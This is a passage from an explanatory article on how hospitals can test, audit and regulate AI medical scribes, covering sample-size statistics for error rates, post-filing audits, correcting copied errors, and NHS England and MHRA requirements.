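If the hospital added up the first three rows, the total would fall from 36 to 34 and the update would look like a slight improvement. The separate scores show that the scribe now fills gaps it used to mark. A hospital might reasonably reject this update, because a signer can see a marked gap but may not notice a plausible invented detail. The change from 12 to 11 is too small to mean anything.

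The hospital has to repeat the test after every model update, so it needs to know when updates happen. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three scribes they tested, although the products update continuously. A contract can require the vendor to give notice, but rerunning some of the scripts every month would also be sensible.

### How many notes to test

The scripts are deliberately difficult, so they can't show how often a scribe makes serious errors in ordinary visits. The hospital needs a random sample of ordinary notes to measure that.

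Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* independent notes would be 0.99*ⁿ*. For 300 notes, that is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a hospital checks 300 notes written by an AI scribe and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the scribe's notes contain one. A scribe with a 1% error rate would get through 300 notes without a serious error only about 5% of the time, and a worse scribe would do so even less often. More generally, if *n* notes contain no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

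A small pilot is weak evidence that an AI scribe is accurate. If the scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes, a pilot of 20 notes has a 36% chance of containing none.

The test is also hard to pass, because even a scribe with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 notes without one only 22% of the time. A hospital can allow for bad luck by deciding in advance to check more notes. With 473 notes it can accept one serious error and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, and with about 630 it can accept two. At the 5.3% rate that physicians reported in Taylor's pilot, 300 drafts would contain about 16 serious errors.

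This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the hospital needs 500 notes without a detected error, not 300.

The error rate may also be higher for some patients than it is overall. NHS England warns that scribes may work less well with some accents, regional dialects or speech disorders. If only 15 of the 300 notes are about patients with a speech disorder, and none of those 15 has a serious error, the serious error rate for those patients could still be as high as 18%.

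### Checking notes after filing

To find out what errors remain in signed notes, the hospital can keep the recordings of a random sample of visits for a few weeks, with the patients' agreement, and have someone compare each recording with the draft and the filed note. If the drafts contained ten serious errors and four are still in the filed notes, the signers caught 60% of them. Signers shouldn't know in advance which notes the hospital will audit, because they would probably check those more carefully.

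If a practice audits 50 notes a month and the vendor updates the model every month, six months of audits will cover 300 notes from six versions of the product, and a problem in the newest version may barely show in the combined results. Automatic checks can flag the riskiest notes while the recordings still exist. Auditors should also read some of the notes that passed these checks, to find problems the checks miss.

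Patients can catch errors that auditors can't. An auditor who hears "Dad had diabetes" can confirm that the note matches, but only the patient would know that they meant their stepfather. Patients can't verify some details, such as what a doctor felt when examining them, and they sometimes misremember what was said.

Many patients will never open a full note. A practice could send them a short message listing the entries most likely to cause harm if wrong, such as new diagnoses, medicines and allergies, and ask whether they are correct. If the message arrives before the practice deletes the recording of the visit, staff can settle a disagreement by listening to the recording. Some patients would need a phone call or help from a relative.

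### Correcting every copy

By the time somebody finds a mistake, it may have been copied into a referral letter, another hospital's system and an AI summary. Correcting the original note doesn't correct these copies, and a wrong copy can undo the correction. For example, if a practice deletes a false penicillin allergy but an old hospital letter still lists it, an AI scribe that draws on the letter could put the allergy back.

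Marking the allergy as "refuted", which HL7's format allows, is therefore safer than deleting it. The entry should show who ruled out the allergy, when and how. If a scribe later finds the old letter, the record will still contain an entry that contradicts it.

The practice also needs to know where the entry went. Its system could log each letter or export that included the allergy, send a correction to every recipient and keep the case open until they confirm they have corrected their copies. That is a lot of work for a misspelt street name but worth doing for an allergy, a diagnosis or a medicine.

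Staff should also look for the same mistake in other patients' records. If an AI scribe changed Cetraben to cetirizine once, it may have done so many times, and a search for recent cetirizine entries might find the other errors.

### What NHS England and the MHRA require

In England, an AI scribe must meet safety requirements whether or not it counts as a medical device. NHS England's July 2026 guidance requires the supplier to complete a safety assessment under a standard called DCB0129. The organisation using the scribe must complete its own under DCB0160, including a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring them.

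Besides having users check every draft, the organisation should audit its notes regularly, review incident reports and collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the supplier's. As an example of an error, the guidance describes a scribe mistaking a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. It lets each organisation define its own measures of accuracy, and it doesn't cover asking patients to read their notes or correcting every copy of an error.

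The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which scribes count as medical devices in Great Britain. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a device. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it files notes and orders tests without review. Reminding a clinician about missing data doesn't by itself make software a device, so vendors can let a scribe mark gaps in a note without changing its status.

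Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends and claims. The MHRA describes two scribes that work identically, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis". A scribe that invents a diagnosis by mistake doesn't automatically become a device, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against such errors.

Medical device makers have a legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA. In October 2025, NHS England still required suppliers on its planned register of scribes to hold class 1 device status, according to the NHS's *Latest news* page on digital regulation. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, which represents patients,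 had found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that the MHRA could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also complain that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The MHRA's position makes sense for software that only summarises. But the scribes in the census also recorded examinations that never took place, and these entries can mislead later readers whatever the manufacturer intended.

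*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the MHRA to NHS leaders, tells boards to make sure their contracts let them audit the supplier and manage changes in what the product does, including when the AI model is updated. A hospital could use such a contract to insist on running its test scripts before each new model is used with patients.
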